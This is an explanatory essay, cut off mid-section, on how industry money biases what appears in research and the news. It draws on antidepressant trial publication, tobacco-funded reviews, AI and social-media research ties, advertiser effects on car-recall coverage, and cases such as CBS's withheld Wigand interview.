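A doctor who read every published report would therefore have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The published trials also overstated how well the drugs worked, by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

This comparison sets the companies' full trial record beside the part that doctors could read, and includes no independent trials. Trial design can't explain the difference, since the published trials are also in the FDA's files. For these drugs, the difference also can't come from companies testing only likely winners, because nearly half of the trials failed to show a clear benefit. But Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing trials or journal editors had rejected them. Editors who find failed trials uninteresting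 can cause the same distortion without any financial tie.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency again judged half of the drugs' 30 trials positive. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the other 15. By the 2022 study's count, the share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones.

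The remaining problems were concentrated in two drugs. Vilazodone had seven trials, and journals published the two successes but none of the five failures. For desvenlafaxine, the company's two failed trials appeared only as a single pooled analysis. The paper handled patients who dropped out differently, which produced a statistically significant benefit, and it reported the separate failures on the fifth page of its results. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the results in the FDA's files, the benefit was small and not significant.

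The overall distortion is the difference between the effect sizes in journals and in the FDA's files. An effect size is the gap between drug and placebo in units of the spread in patients' scores. For the older drugs, it was 0.41 in journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the newer ones, it was 0.29 and 0.24, so the overstatement had halved. Counting only doses that the FDA had clearly approved eliminated the remaining overstatement, but that test is generous because the agency approves the doses that did best.

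Turner and colleagues credit much of the improvement to new rules. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required registration for many trials. The rules coincided with lawsuits and bad publicity, so the improvement might have happened without the rules. Trials had also grown, from a median of about 148 patients to about 440, and larger trials produce fewer chance results that could be reported selectively. Enforcement of the law has been lax, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. Turner and colleagues had earlier found that journals often reported serious side effects of the older antidepressants incompletely. The follow-up covers only benefits, so it doesn't show whether that has changed.

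### Reviews of passive smoking

Review articles on the same subject draw on largely the same studies, so a difference in conclusions between reviewers with industry ties and independent reviewers can't come from companies running trials of better products. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, by Bero, describes a 1998 comparison of this kind by Bero and Deborah Barnes. They collected 106 reviews on whether secondhand smoke harms health, scored their quality, and recorded whether the reviewers had ties to the tobacco industry.

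The tie was the only factor associated with a review's conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (interval 16.4 to 476.5). Bero's chapter describes reviews that found no harm as "about 90 times more likely" to have industry funding, which mistakes a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of independent reviews found no harm, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives almost 10 to 1, which means 91% of tied reviews would find no harm. Tied reviews would then be about nine times as likely as independent ones to find no harm, or between about six and ten times as likely at the two ends of the interval. This is still far larger than any difference Cochrane found in drug trials.

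Barnes and Bero found no link between a review's quality and its conclusion, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. The odds ratio for quality was 1.5, with an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so quality might have had a large effect in either direction. Their analysis does show that differences in quality between tied and independent reviews can't explain the effect of the tie.

A link between tobacco funding and a review's conclusions doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies could hire scientists who already doubted the danger, a process that Holman and Bruner modelled as industrial selection. A policy maker who counted reviews on each side would have been misled either way.

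The American Cancer Society and a University of California programme for research on tobacco-related disease funded Bero's work. Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review, so the two findings aren't wholly separate evidence, although they concern different industries and use different data.

### Judging by method or by funder

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman in 1993 and the physician Lisa Rosenbaum in 2015 argued that readers should judge a study by its methods rather than its funder. A sound experiment is still sound if a company funded it, and dismissing it for that reason doesn't identify a flaw in it.

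Even the tobacco industry's record gives the argument some support. Some of the industry's criticisms of the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1992 assessment of passive smoking were correct, so ignoring all of the industry's comments would have left errors in the report. Bero writes that the agency revised the report in response and that this improved it, though the volume of industry comments probably delayed the report.

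The Cochrane review checked for the flaws that a careful reader of methods would look for. Company-funded studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, hiding the assignments in advance, or following patients to the end. They were no more likely to report outcomes selectively. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment, with a ratio of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50). A reader who followed Rothman's advice would have passed the company studies on every check and, if the gap reflects bias, still come away with too favourable a picture.

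Ordinary quality checks don't cover whether a company compared its drug with a weak rival treatment, and they can't detect selective publication. The 11 antidepressant trials that journals presented as successes may have been well run, but inspecting those papers would not have revealed the 22 unpublished trials.

The strength of this reply depends on what else a reader can see. For the two antidepressants approved in 2013, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, Turner and colleagues found that journals had reported every trial faithfully. A doctor who knew this would have little reason to discount a well-run company trial of either drug for selective publication. A complete public list of trials therefore removes much of the need to be suspicious of the funder. The remaining gap in Cochrane's data also has other possible explanations, including better products and quality checks that are too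 coarse to catch some faults.

Cochrane's rules require reviewers to include studies regardless of who funded them. The 2025 version of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review of whether vaping helps smokers quit, includes studies funded by tobacco and vaping companies. Its conclusions did not change when the reviewers repeated the analysis without those studies. This comparison tests whether company-funded studies change the conclusions, but it works only where enough independent studies remain.

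The *Journal of Epidemiology* refuses to consider research with tobacco funding. Iso, Matsuo and colleagues (2018) justify the ban in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* by the duty of the Japanese society that owns the journal to prevent deaths from tobacco. Their argument is about whom the journal should help, and it doesn't depend on whether tobacco-funded findings are false. Cochrane's general approach has critics too. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* (2023), a guide for reviewers of research on harmful industries, warns that applying the standard rules without adjustment may lead to misleading conclusions, and gives sponsorship bias as an example.

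### Who studies social media

Technology research has nothing comparable to the FDA's files, so scholars have started with the simpler task of identifying researchers with industry ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had worked jointly with those companies' staff. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years.

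By this measure, 49% of the articles had a tie that the authors should have disclosed. A reader could have identified a link to industry from the article itself in only 20% of them. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that should have been disclosed.

The definition is broad enough to include a grant from one company to an author who writes about another, and the most common tie was past collaboration, which need not involve payment. But the search also missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked academic editors' CVs against their public sources, the sources showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Consulting, gifts and shareholdings usually leave no public record. The true proportion is therefore probably higher than 49% on their definition, though a reader interested only in financial ties might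 prefer a narrower one.

Only 21% of authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Of the 80 academic editors whom Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify, 34% had ties, which no published article mentioned. Only editors with ties ever handled papers by their own recent co-authors. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the team put the share of articles with a company link among their authors, editors or reviewers at about 80%. The reviewer estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that the few reviewers who gave their names resemble those who didn't.

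Google had paid for two of the four researchers' accommodation at a conference. One of the two had also worked on a project with a small Meta grant, though he received none of the money. The researchers disclosed these ties in the same detail they want from others.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the articles into five topics by the literature each one cites. Company ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, where many studies ask volunteers whether they would pass on false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how networks of users behave. The researchers suspect that industry is steering attention towards users' choices and away from platform design.

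This is evidence of selection in the subjects studied, though every article could still be correct. If companies support 50 studies of gullible users and five of the algorithm that ranks their posts, a politician who reads them all will learn much more about the users than about the algorithm. Detecting bias in the findings would require comparing tied and independent studies of the same question, as the drug reviewers did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

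Even company influence on research topics is an inference. Companies may have moved researchers towards studying misinformation or funded those who already did, and the data can't show which. The field's mathematicians might also need company money or data less, whatever the companies want. Whichever explanation is right, articles with company ties attracted about twice as much attention on average as independent ones, counting citations, news stories, policy documents and social media.

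### Company money in AI research

Two studies have counted industry links in AI research, and their figures differ widely because they count different things. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field of computing that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. They counted a conflict of interest whenever at least one author listed a company as an employer or affiliation. That was true of 28% of the papers, and of more than a third of those from 2024.

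Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors (2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*. They counted a paper as company-funded only if it acknowledged money from a company. The share of company-funded papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when their data end.

| Study | Research covered | What counts as a tie | Share of papers |
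| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Social media, in prominent journals | Funding, employment or collaboration in public records | 49% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | The same articles | A link that readers can find in the article | 20% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language processing, 2000–2024 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | An acknowledgement of company funding | 10% |

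Both AI studies include the two largest language-processing conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in 11% of language-processing papers from 2018 to 2022, while Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on more than a quarter of papers in each of those years. Much of the difference arises because companies that pay authors' salaries are seldom listed as funders. Neither measure captures free computing time, early access to a model or an author's shares. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention an earlier study of AI ethics, which found that 59% of the papers it examined had an author with financial ties to a big technology company.

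The apparent fall after 2020 may reflect a change in where companies publish rather than a loss of interest. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies increasingly skip the conferences and use preprint servers or their own websites, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 report. If so, counts of conference papers leave out the documents in which companies describe their main products.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and ten for papers with no funding. Citation counts don't measure bias or accuracy. Companies release software tools and datasets that other researchers use and cite, and they hire people who are already well known. Funding type also explains little of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation, but the usual method is to square the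 correlation, which gives less than 2%.

None of these counts compares what tied and independent researchers found. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing how the two groups present their findings and how authors' work changes after they join a company. They have published their data for such comparisons. A comparison like Cochrane's would need many studies that measure the same outcome for similar AI products. Studies of whether AI tools make programmers faster are one possible source, since both vendors and outsiders have run them. A comparison like Turner's would need a complete list of a company's tests, including unpublished ones.

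Researchers would also have to sort the studies correctly. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main language-processing conferences don't require a statement of competing interests, and propose adding one to the submission form. In the social media research, relying on the articles' own disclosures would have put 80% of the articles in the independent group, although more than a third of that group had ties. If 50% of the truly independent articles favoured the companies, and the true risk ratio was 1.27, as in the drug trials, the mislabelled articles would raise the favourable share of the "independent" group to 55%. The measured ratio would then fall to about 1.16, making company influence look weaker than it was.

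## Statistical studies of advertisers, owners and sources in the news

Money is easier to trace in the news than in research, because anyone can count the articles newspapers print and market-research firms estimate what each advertiser spends in each paper. The main difficulty in comparing coverage with advertising spending is that advertisers and readers often want the same articles, so a correlation may not mean that the advertising influenced the coverage.

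### Car recalls in 115 newspapers

Suppose a Detroit newspaper carries $200,000 of Ford advertising a month and writes about a Ford safety recall in 12 months out of every 100, while a newspaper in a town with few Ford drivers carries $50,000 and writes about one in 4 months out of 100. Both differences probably arise because Detroit has many Ford drivers, who want to read about recalls, and Ford advertises where its customers live. A simple comparison of the two newspapers would instead suggest that Ford's advertising leads to more coverage of its recalls, which Ford is unlikely to want.

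In this example the readers' interest hides any influence Ford has. Readers' interest can also look like advertiser influence where there is none. A hunting magazine may praise rifles because its readers like them, and rifle makers would advertise there anyway.

*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2017) examines car recalls because readers benefit from news of them, while the manufacturers that advertise would prefer less coverage. A US manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, repair the cars free of charge and write to the owners. News of the recall is still useful to readers because many of these letters never arrive, for example when the owner has moved or bought the car second-hand.

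The economists took the agency's list of more than 1,800 recalls by nine large manufacturers between 2000 and 2014. They then searched 115 daily newspapers and found about 13,600 articles containing "safety", "recall" and a manufacturer's name. They also had monthly estimates of each manufacturer's advertising spending in each paper. The agency's list gives the study much of its strength because it includes the recalls that newspapers could have reported as well as those they did.

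The study compared each newspaper with itself over time. For example, it tested whether the Detroit paper wrote less than usual about Ford's recalls when Ford had spent more than usual on advertising in it over the previous two years. This method, called adding newspaper-manufacturer effects, removes any lasting difference between Detroit and other towns. The table shows how doubling a manufacturer's advertising changed the chance that a newspaper ran any article about that manufacturer's recalls in a given month. That chance averaged about 7%.

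| What the comparison holds constant | Change in the chance of an article |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | +0.64 percentage points |
| The pairing of newspaper and manufacturer | −0.36 |
| The pairing, local ownership of that make, vehicles recalled and the paper's size | −0.45 |
| All of the above, and events that affected every newspaper that month | −0.19 |

The raw figure has the wrong sign, as in the Detroit example, but the sign reverses when the comparison is made within each pairing. Newspapers also wrote more about a make's recalls where more local people drove that make, so readers' interest did have the opposite effect.

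The table gives smaller figures than Beattie and colleagues do. They write that doubling advertising cut the chance of coverage by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, or 3% to 10% of the baseline chance. But they measured advertising in natural logarithms, and they seem to have treated a one-unit rise, which multiplies spending by about 2.7, as a doubling. Doubling advertising would cut the chance by 0.2 to 0.45 points, or about 3% to 6% of the baseline.

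On either calculation, the effect on one newspaper is modest. Doubling car advertising produced a far smaller gap than the one in the hospital chatbot example, where the newspaper with the advertiser reported 30% of real faults and the independent one 50%. The effect was stronger for the largest advertisers. When one of them raised its spending by a standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the average newspaper's recall coverage fell by 24%.

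The effect was also larger for more important recalls. It was more than twice as large for defects in parts such as brakes, airbags and engines as for those in seats or sunroofs, and about three and a half times as large for recalls that affected more than the median number of vehicles. The economists had predicted this, since a manufacturer has little reason to pay for silence about minor defects. The distortion is therefore largest for the recalls that matter most to people who use news to track safety problems.

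For the 54 recalls of more than a million vehicles, the gap in coverage between high and low advertisers was widest in the month after the announcement. Beattie and colleagues suggest that a newspaper may feel obliged to announce a recall but not to keep writing about it. If that holds for AI, newspapers would be most likely not to publish the later articles about an incident's cause and scale when a big advertiser is involved.

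The study measured coverage and car ownership imprecisely. An article that compared a Toyota recall with an older Ford one counted as coverage of both. The economists took local car ownership from surveys in 2001 and 2009 and interpolated the other years, which could miss changes in a make's popularity. But if a make became more popular in a town between surveys, both its advertising and the coverage of its recalls would tend to rise, which would make the advertiser's influence look smaller than it was. A rival explanation would need something that both raised a manufacturer's spending at one newspaper and lowered readers' interest in defects in its cars.

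### Rival newspapers, Craigslist and steady customers

Besley and Prat's model of media capture predicts that silencing the news costs more where there are more outlets, and the recall data fit this prediction. More advertising was associated with less coverage in metropolitan areas with one or two newspapers, but this association disappeared in areas with three or more.

The opposite happened when newspapers lost other income. Craigslist, a website for free classified advertisements, reached different US counties at different times, so the economists could compare changes at newspapers where it had arrived with changes at those it had not yet reached. Its arrival strengthened the link between car advertising and missing recall coverage. This happened only at newspapers that employed a manager for classified advertising, which probably had the most to lose. A newspaper that has lost one source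 of revenue seems to become more careful to protect the others. AI companies are now offering money to publishers with shrinking revenue.

Spending by local car dealers was associated with less coverage at small papers, while spending by national manufacturers had this effect mainly at large ones. Beattie and colleagues think the dealers benefit from knowing the people who run a small paper.

Advertising in the six months before a recall had no measurable effect on coverage, nor did advertising more than two years before it. The effect came from spending between six months and two years before the recall, and manufacturers that advertised heavily in every month got less recall coverage than their total spending would predict. One possible reason is that manufacturers often know a recall is coming and could easily exploit a newspaper that rewarded last-minute advertising. The economists also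 found no sign that manufacturers changed their spending after unfavourable coverage. Either newspapers face no threat of losing advertising, or they so rarely provoke manufacturers to cut it that the data contain few examples.

Beattie and colleagues' least convincing finding is that coverage after a recall was associated with fewer fatal crashes in the recalled make. But in their regressions, more articles were generally associated with more deaths, presumably because fatal crashes attract reporters. That association was weaker after a recall but did not reverse, which is thin evidence that the articles saved lives.

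The authors became more cautious about the link between coverage and deaths. The 2017 abstract offered suggestive evidence that lower coverage "increases auto fatalities". In the version of *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* that *Management Science* published in 2021, less coverage "is associated with" more fatal accidents. The published abstract also describes the favoured manufacturers as those that advertised more regularly over the previous two years, while the earlier one described them only as the newspapers' advertisers. The findings on severe recalls, competing newspapers and online platforms are the same in both.

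### Cigarettes and mutual funds

*Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) covered 99 US magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. In a given year, 11.9% of magazines without cigarette advertisements published an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3% of magazines with them. After allowing for other influences on coverage, the odds ratio for magazines with cigarette advertisements was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.30), so the data are consistent with no difference.

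The evidence was stronger when the analysis used cigarettes' share of a magazine's advertising revenue. Magazines with the average share, 6%, were 38% less likely to cover the risks of smoking than those with no cigarette advertising (interval 18% to 55%). Among women's magazines, the yearly chance of publishing an article on those risks was 11.7% without cigarette advertisements and 5.0% with them. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.13 (0.02 to 0.69), but those percentages give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.4, so much of the apparent effect comes from the statistical adjustments.

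Unlike the recall study, these comparisons leave open other explanations for the link between advertising and coverage. An editor who worried about smoking might refuse cigarette advertisements and also commission articles about lung cancer, without any influence from advertisers. Smokers may also dislike reading about the risks, and cigarette companies would want to advertise in the magazines that smokers buy. Warner and colleagues call their evidence strong, which is fair for the link itself but not for what causes it.

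Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, studied recommendations of mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors. A fund's quality is easier to measure because its fees and returns are public. Between 1998 and 2002 the magazine *Money* published an annual list of 100 recommended funds. In an average year, 84% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in *Money* had at least one fund on the list, compared with 7% of those that had spent nothing there. Much of the gap arose because big advertisers run more funds, but an individual fund from a big advertiser was still more than twice as likely to make the list.

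The two economists then allowed for past returns, fees, size, ratings and each company's total advertising. Companies that advertised more in a magazine still tended to get more recommendations there, in *Money* and in its competitors *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*. The economists estimate that eight or nine of the 100 funds on *Money*'s list would have just missed it without the advertising. In the other two magazines, advertising seems to have changed about 22% of the favourable mentions. It had no clear effect on unfavourable ones.

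Reuter and Zitzewitz found no such link at the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Mutual funds supplied 1% and 4% of those newspapers' advertising revenue, compared with 15% to 28% at the three magazines. This fits Warner's finding that dependence on advertising matters more than the presence of advertisements. But the study covered only five publications, so it is weak evidence of how much dependence leads to bias, and the *Journal* column it examined mixed praise with ordinary news. Reuter and Zitzewitz think advertisers' influence is the most plausible explanation for the link at the magazines, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out others, because companies chose where to advertise.

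Readers lost little money from the bias, because the funds that advertising had probably moved onto the lists did about as well as those they had displaced. A favourable mention in one of the magazines still brought a fund 7% to 8% more money over the next year. *Consumer Reports*, which takes no advertising, did no better at choosing funds. Its recommended US share funds earned slightly less than comparable funds, although the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for risk.

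### Experts with ties to drug makers

An outlet with no financial tie can still pass on the views of people who have one. Moynihan, Bero and colleagues (2000), in *Coverage by the News Media of the Benefits and Risks of Medications*, sampled 180 newspaper articles and 27 television reports from 1994 to 1998 about pravastatin for cholesterol, alendronate for osteoporosis and aspirin for preventing heart disease. The first two drugs were new and under patent. The researchers looked up the experts and studies that each story cited and checked their published papers for funding from the drug's maker.

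Of the 170 stories that cited an expert or a study, 85 cited at least one with a financial tie to the manufacturer, and only 33 of those 85 disclosed the tie. Among stories on the patented drugs, 84 of 119 cited a tied source, compared with one of 51 on aspirin. None of the 14 television stories with a tied source disclosed the tie. The counts of tied sources are probably low, because the researchers could find only ties that the experts had declared in scientific journals.

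One evening in May 1996, three US networks reported a trial of alendronate and said the drug could halve the risk of hip fracture, but none explained that the risk had fallen from 2% to 1%. A CBS reporter called the results "almost miraculous", and no network mentioned that the researcher on screen had received money from the manufacturer.

Among stories that put a figure on a drug's benefit, 85% of those about aspirin gave only the relative change, such as "halved", compared with 87% and 80% for the two patented drugs. Reporters left out the absolute risk about as often in the aspirin stories, where hardly any sources had ties, so habit or lack of space explains the omission better than the manufacturer's influence does. The study shows that audiences heard from experts without knowing about their ties, but not that those experts made the stories more favourable.

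Stories that different newspapers had based on the same wire-agency report, and that therefore had one origin, made up 14% of the sample.

*Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* calls on academics to declare their interests whenever they speak to the press and on reporters to ask about them. It also says that academics may hesitate because a declaration can itself become news. In a ten-year analysis of news about scientists' conflicts of interest, nearly one story in ten made the front page.

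### Owners

Statistical studies have mostly found less influence from owners than from advertisers, at least until recently. Gentzkow and Shapiro reported in 2010 that the political slant of US newspapers followed their readers' views and that owners' politics explained little. DellaVigna and Hermle looked for favouritism in film reviews by outlets whose parent company had a stake in the film, and found none. In the recall study, a manufacturer's advertising in one newspaper had no detectable effect on other newspapers with the same owner.

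In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) traced the owners of 4,578 news websites with substantial political coverage in the United States, Canada and eight European countries, and used a large database of online news to measure how similar their coverage was. On a scale from zero to one, similarity in the events covered averaged 0.42 for pairs of websites with the same owner and 0.04 for pairs with different owners.

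A gap like that could arise because owners buy similar websites. So the two economists also followed the same pairs from 2020 to 2023, and found that a pair's score was 0.33 higher when it shared an owner. Pairs that later came under one owner had not been growing more alike beforehand. Shared ownership was also linked to a more similar tone in the pair's articles, and this link was about twice as strong for political events as for others.

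They suggest two causes. Sister websites can reuse each other's articles at almost no cost, so they would cover the same events on any subject. An owner with political views might also make the tone of their political coverage more alike. The data can't completely separate either cause from other changes that come with a takeover, because owners weren't assigned at random.

The older findings can still be right, because the two studies asked different questions. Gentzkow and Shapiro asked whether owners move newspapers' politics away from their readers', and Matter and Widmer asked whether websites with the same owner resemble each other. Two papers with the same owner could run identical articles that suit the readers of both. Matter and Widmer describe their results as complementing the earlier study, and point out that reusing articles was much harder in print.

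Neither study shows whether an owner protects its own business interests, which is the main worry with AI. Other researchers, several of them cited by Matter and Widmer, have documented particular owners doing so. An owner might interfere only in the few stories that affect its other businesses, and that would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary articles.

The similarity matters for a forecaster even if no owner ever interferes, because the silence of six sister websites about an AI incident may be no more informative than the silence of one. Owners can be hard to identify. Matter and Widmer found a single ultimate owner behind 57% of the websites, while the websites with several had a median of 71 ultimate owners.

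Journalists report pressure from owners more often in countries where fewer owners dominate online news. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared a survey of journalists in 55 countries with the concentration of online news traffic among owners. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it remained after adjusting for national income, internet access and population. The correlation is moderate, and the countries also differ in many other ways, such as press freedom.

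In a 2020 press release, *Newspapers report on car safety recalls less when manufacturers advertise more*, Graham Beattie recommended limits on the concentration of media ownership and more competition between outlets. The recall study supports more competition better than it supports ownership limits, because the number of local newspapers made a difference and sister papers did not.

### Who sets the agenda in AI news

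Researchers have mostly described AI news coverage without linking it to financial interests. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government.

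The study classified sources by employer, so a professor with a company grant counted as a university source. Given how many social media researchers turned out to have company ties, the share of sources with such ties was probably higher than a third. The count shows who chose the subject, but not whether the coverage was too favorable, since a reporter can start from a press release and write a hostile article.

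Advertising may strengthen that role. Gambaro and Puglisi, cited by Beattie and colleagues, studied 13 Italian companies and found that newspapers wrote more often about the companies that advertised more with them, especially after the companies had issued press releases. Readers' interest could explain some of that, as it does in the Detroit example.

More recent analyses have concentrated on themes and tone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes growing attention to inequality, surveillance and bias, alongside continued promotion of the technology. It also reports a study of state-aligned media in China, whose coverage was consistently positive and almost never mentioned risks. This is the clearest link between an outlet's backer and its tone on AI, although censorship or national pride could produce that tone without any payment.

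*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) covers 12,924 articles from 12 news sources, each labelled with the moral of its story, its tone and the industry concerned. Its subtitle refers to a "cautionary bias" in news from North America, where the largest AI companies are based. If those companies' money were softening coverage everywhere, one might expect a favourable bias instead. But an outlet could criticise AI in general while treating the one company that pays it more leniently, and national averages can hide this. Testing for it would require labels for each outlet's funding and for the company in each article.

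*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political leaning. Because the incident trackers draw on that coverage, risks that a country's editors find uninteresting will tend to appear rarely in the trackers, however common they are.

### The missing study of licensing deals

No published study appears to have tested whether a licensing deal changes how a newspaper covers the AI company that pays for it. The car study is the closest model. Using a similar approach, a researcher could compare each newspaper's coverage of a company before and after the deal, then compare that change with changes in the same paper's coverage of AI companies that don't pay it and in other papers' coverage of the paying company.

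Such a study would be difficult. There is no government list of AI failures like the car recall list, so the researcher would need events from outside the news, such as court filings or companies' own notices of faults. Publishers choose whether to sign, and managers who like AI may both sign sooner and employ editors who like it. A deal might also make readers more interested in the company, which is the same problem as in Detroit. Car advertising had its effect only after six months, so a researcher who stopped three months after the signing might wrongly conclude that the deal had no effect.

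There may also be too few deals to detect an influence on coverage. Beattie and colleagues had more than 131,000 monthly observations. A study of 30 publishers' coverage of five AI companies over two years would have 3,600. If deals were in force for half of those, and the chance of a critical article was 7% a month, as it was for recalls, luck alone could easily produce a difference of 1.7 percentage points between the two halves. That is nearly four times the largest effect of doubling car advertising, so the study could miss an influence as large as that one. Counting something more frequent than critical articles, such as quotes from the company's critics, would work better.

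## Case histories from tobacco, drug companies and technology journalism

Comparisons across many newspapers or trials can show that money and reporting are correlated, but they can't show what an executive knew or why an editor dropped a particular story. Memos and sworn testimony sometimes can, and in a few well-known cases they have become public, so readers can compare them with what companies and the press told people at the time.

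### The cigarette makers' promise and their files

In January 1954 the main US cigarette companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in hundreds of newspapers. Medical evidence against smoking was growing. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a history of the industry's dealings with science, cites a 1939 paper by two surgeons linking smoking to lung cancer and a 1950 confirmation in a leading medical journal. The companies replied that nobody had proved the link. They called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would pay for studies with outside scientists as advisers.

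Smokers in 1954 saw the tobacco industry paying to have its own product investigated, but they couldn't see why. John Hill, the head of a large public relations firm, had persuaded the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. Their money could draw more attention to researchers who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, and keep the controversy going.

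The first large set of internal papers reached researchers in the mid-1990s, after a paralegal copied thousands of pages at a law firm working for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a review of the lessons from tobacco, dates the first research on such documents to 1995. According to the review, the industry had known that its products were addictive and caused cancer. A 1989 planning document for a large UK-based company showed that the industry also knew its voluntary limits on marketing didn't work. The companies promoted the limits anyway, to head off binding rules and gain access to governments.

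Two 1998 settlements with US states and a later federal racketeering ruling require the tobacco companies to publish the internal documents they hand over in lawsuits about smoking and health. The first research on these documents appeared 41 years after the Frank Statement, and the settlements came 44 years after it.

The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that cigarettes were dangerous, before the tobacco companies' files became public. The files changed how much weight industry-funded science deserved, including the reviews of passive smoking whose conclusions closely followed their authors' ties to the industry. The files are still incomplete. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, an analysis of how the companies dealt with a US scientific committee, lists documents that they continue to withhold as privileged or confidential. It also acknowledges that the written record can't prove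 that the companies' presentations changed the committee's report.

### The interview CBS held back

Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former director of research, told Mike Wallace of CBS's *60 Minutes* in 1995 that "We're a nicotine delivery business" (CBS News, *60 Minutes' most famous whistleblower*, 2016). The company's lawyer had written much the same thing 32 years earlier, but few people as senior as Wigand had said it in public.

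Viewers didn't hear it that year. According to the journalism magazine AJR, the producer, Lowell Bergman, was still checking Wigand's allegations in early November when CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, ordered the programme to drop the story. She warned that Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement and that CBS could face a huge lawsuit for inducing him to break it, a form of tortious interference. Wallace, however, told PBS that the programme's regular lawyers had already vetted the story and found it safe.

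On November 12, 1995 Wallace told the audience that CBS could not show a crucial interview with a tobacco insider, as the Lehigh University site History on Trial describes. The public therefore knew that something was missing and was told why. It could also find out about several other reasons for caution:

- ABC had recently apologised on air to settle a $10 billion suit by two tobacco companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘60 Minutes’ Strikes a Match but Blows It Out*.
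- Westinghouse was about to buy CBS for $5.4 billion, and Kaden reportedly stood to make millions from the sale.
- The family of CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, controlled Lorillard, another cigarette company.

A second article in the Los Angeles Times (1995) called the theories about the sale and Lorillard "sheer speculation", though legitimate. Wallace said later that Lorillard had also been negotiating to buy some of Brown & Williamson's brands, which the audience couldn't have known. Even with that information, nobody can say how much each motive counted. Each gave the network a reason to stay silent, and the threat of a lawsuit would have worried even a network with no tobacco interests.

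CBS withheld its interview with Wigand for 12 weeks. In January 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* printed his sworn testimony, which left the network with much less to gain by withholding the interview, and CBS broadcast it on February 4. This fits Besley and Prat's argument that suppressing a story costs more when a rival can run it.

In the delayed broadcast, transcribed on the campaign site McSpotlight, Wallace says Brown & Williamson had hired a public relations consultant to help plant damaging stories about Wigand in major newspapers. The *Journal* checked the allegations against Wigand and reported "scant evidence" for them.

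### Study 329 and the patients' records

In 2001 a journal of child psychiatry published Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in 275 depressed adolescents. The drug's maker, now called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), had sponsored the trial. Martin Keller and 21 co-authors compared paroxetine with a placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, and described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective".

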